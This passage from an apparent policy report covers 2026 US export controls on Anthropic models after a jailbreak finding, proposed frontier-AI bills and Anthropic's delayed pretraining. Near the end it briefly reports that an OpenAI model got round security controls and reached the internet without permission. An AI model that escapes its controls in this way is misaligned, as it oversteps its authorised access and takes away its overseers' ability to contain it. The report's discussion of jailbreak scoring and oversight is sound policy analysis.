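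Anthropic objected that the method exposed no unusual capability. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could repeat the test. If the result is right, the shutdown took away a model that defenders were using, while attackers could still get almost all of the same capabilities elsewhere.

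The government was also using its legal powers in a new way. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that officials had previously tried to control a model's weights, but had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. Officials also treated access over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to control remote access. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered citizens of every foreign country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

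The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rules on Mythos 5. On 30 June the department ended the controls on both models (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026), and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic had accepted conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that it agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on rules for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or circumstances changed. Anthropic also published four commitments of its own:

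- It would give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
- It would quickly tell the government about serious ways round its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

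Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very low on added capability. A government could reasonably want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

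The episode shows that a government can impose a delay in an afternoon with one letter, whereas a treaty or a law would take years. But officials could lift the restriction just as easily, and it lasted 18 days. Some European lawmakers concluded that the United States held a "kill switch" over technology their countries used, which gives them a reason to build or buy a substitute.

The government also sought limits on OpenAI's next model, this time through a request with no legal force. On 26 June, after showing the government what GPT-5.6 could do, OpenAI agreed to release it first to a small group of trusted partners. It shared their names with the government and expected wider availability within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier had probably made the request harder to refuse.

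### Bills that would let the government stop a release

A law could give companies more certainty about when the government may intervene. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other serious proposals made by 4 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models tested, and none would override stronger state laws.

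| Bill | Sponsors | Power over a release | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | The government could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding safety standards | Revised bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | The government could block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

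The difference between a power to block and a requirement for approval matters most when the regulator is slow. If the government can only block, a developer can release a model unless officials act in time, and they cannot recall published weights. If the developer needs approval, the model stays off the market until officials finish their work. Requiring approval therefore gives more protection against an irreversible mistake, but it also makes the public wait longer for harmless models.

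None of the proposals will take effect soon. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law. By comparison, open-weight models have recently taken only four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's similar proposals regulatory capture, because large companies can afford the fixed costs of testing and small ones cannot. This is a good argument against testing every small model, but a much weaker one against a rule that covers only the few companies that train the most capable models.

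Anthropic's lobbying gave critics some reason for suspicion. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for the power to block both training and release when a model's capabilities outrun its safeguards.

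### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

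Some reports described this as a delayed release. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, is one example, though the article explains that the company had put off training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers could still use all the current models. Amodei said in the same essay that Anthropic had separately pushed back its release schedule for frontier models, and this may have added to the confusion.

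Postponing training avoids the main objection in *Beware delaying public deployment*, at least for the next model, because Anthropic's staff cannot use that model while the public waits. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when a new model is much more powerful.

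A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if progress is fast. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now brings roughly as much progress on those tasks as 12 weeks did then. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work.

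Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the decision to delay and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in attacking encryption, and the shares had been listed for less than two weeks. But the rise counts against the idea that investors will not let a listed company wait at all.

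Anthropic's rivals responded with proposals. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI should surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British plan for an international agreement. None of the responses that VandeHei and Allen collected two days later included a matching postponement. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, but it did so because one of them had got round security controls and reached the internet without permission, rather than because a competitor had held back.

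Even if every American company had joined in, the delay could not have lasted long without China. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he fears authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first.
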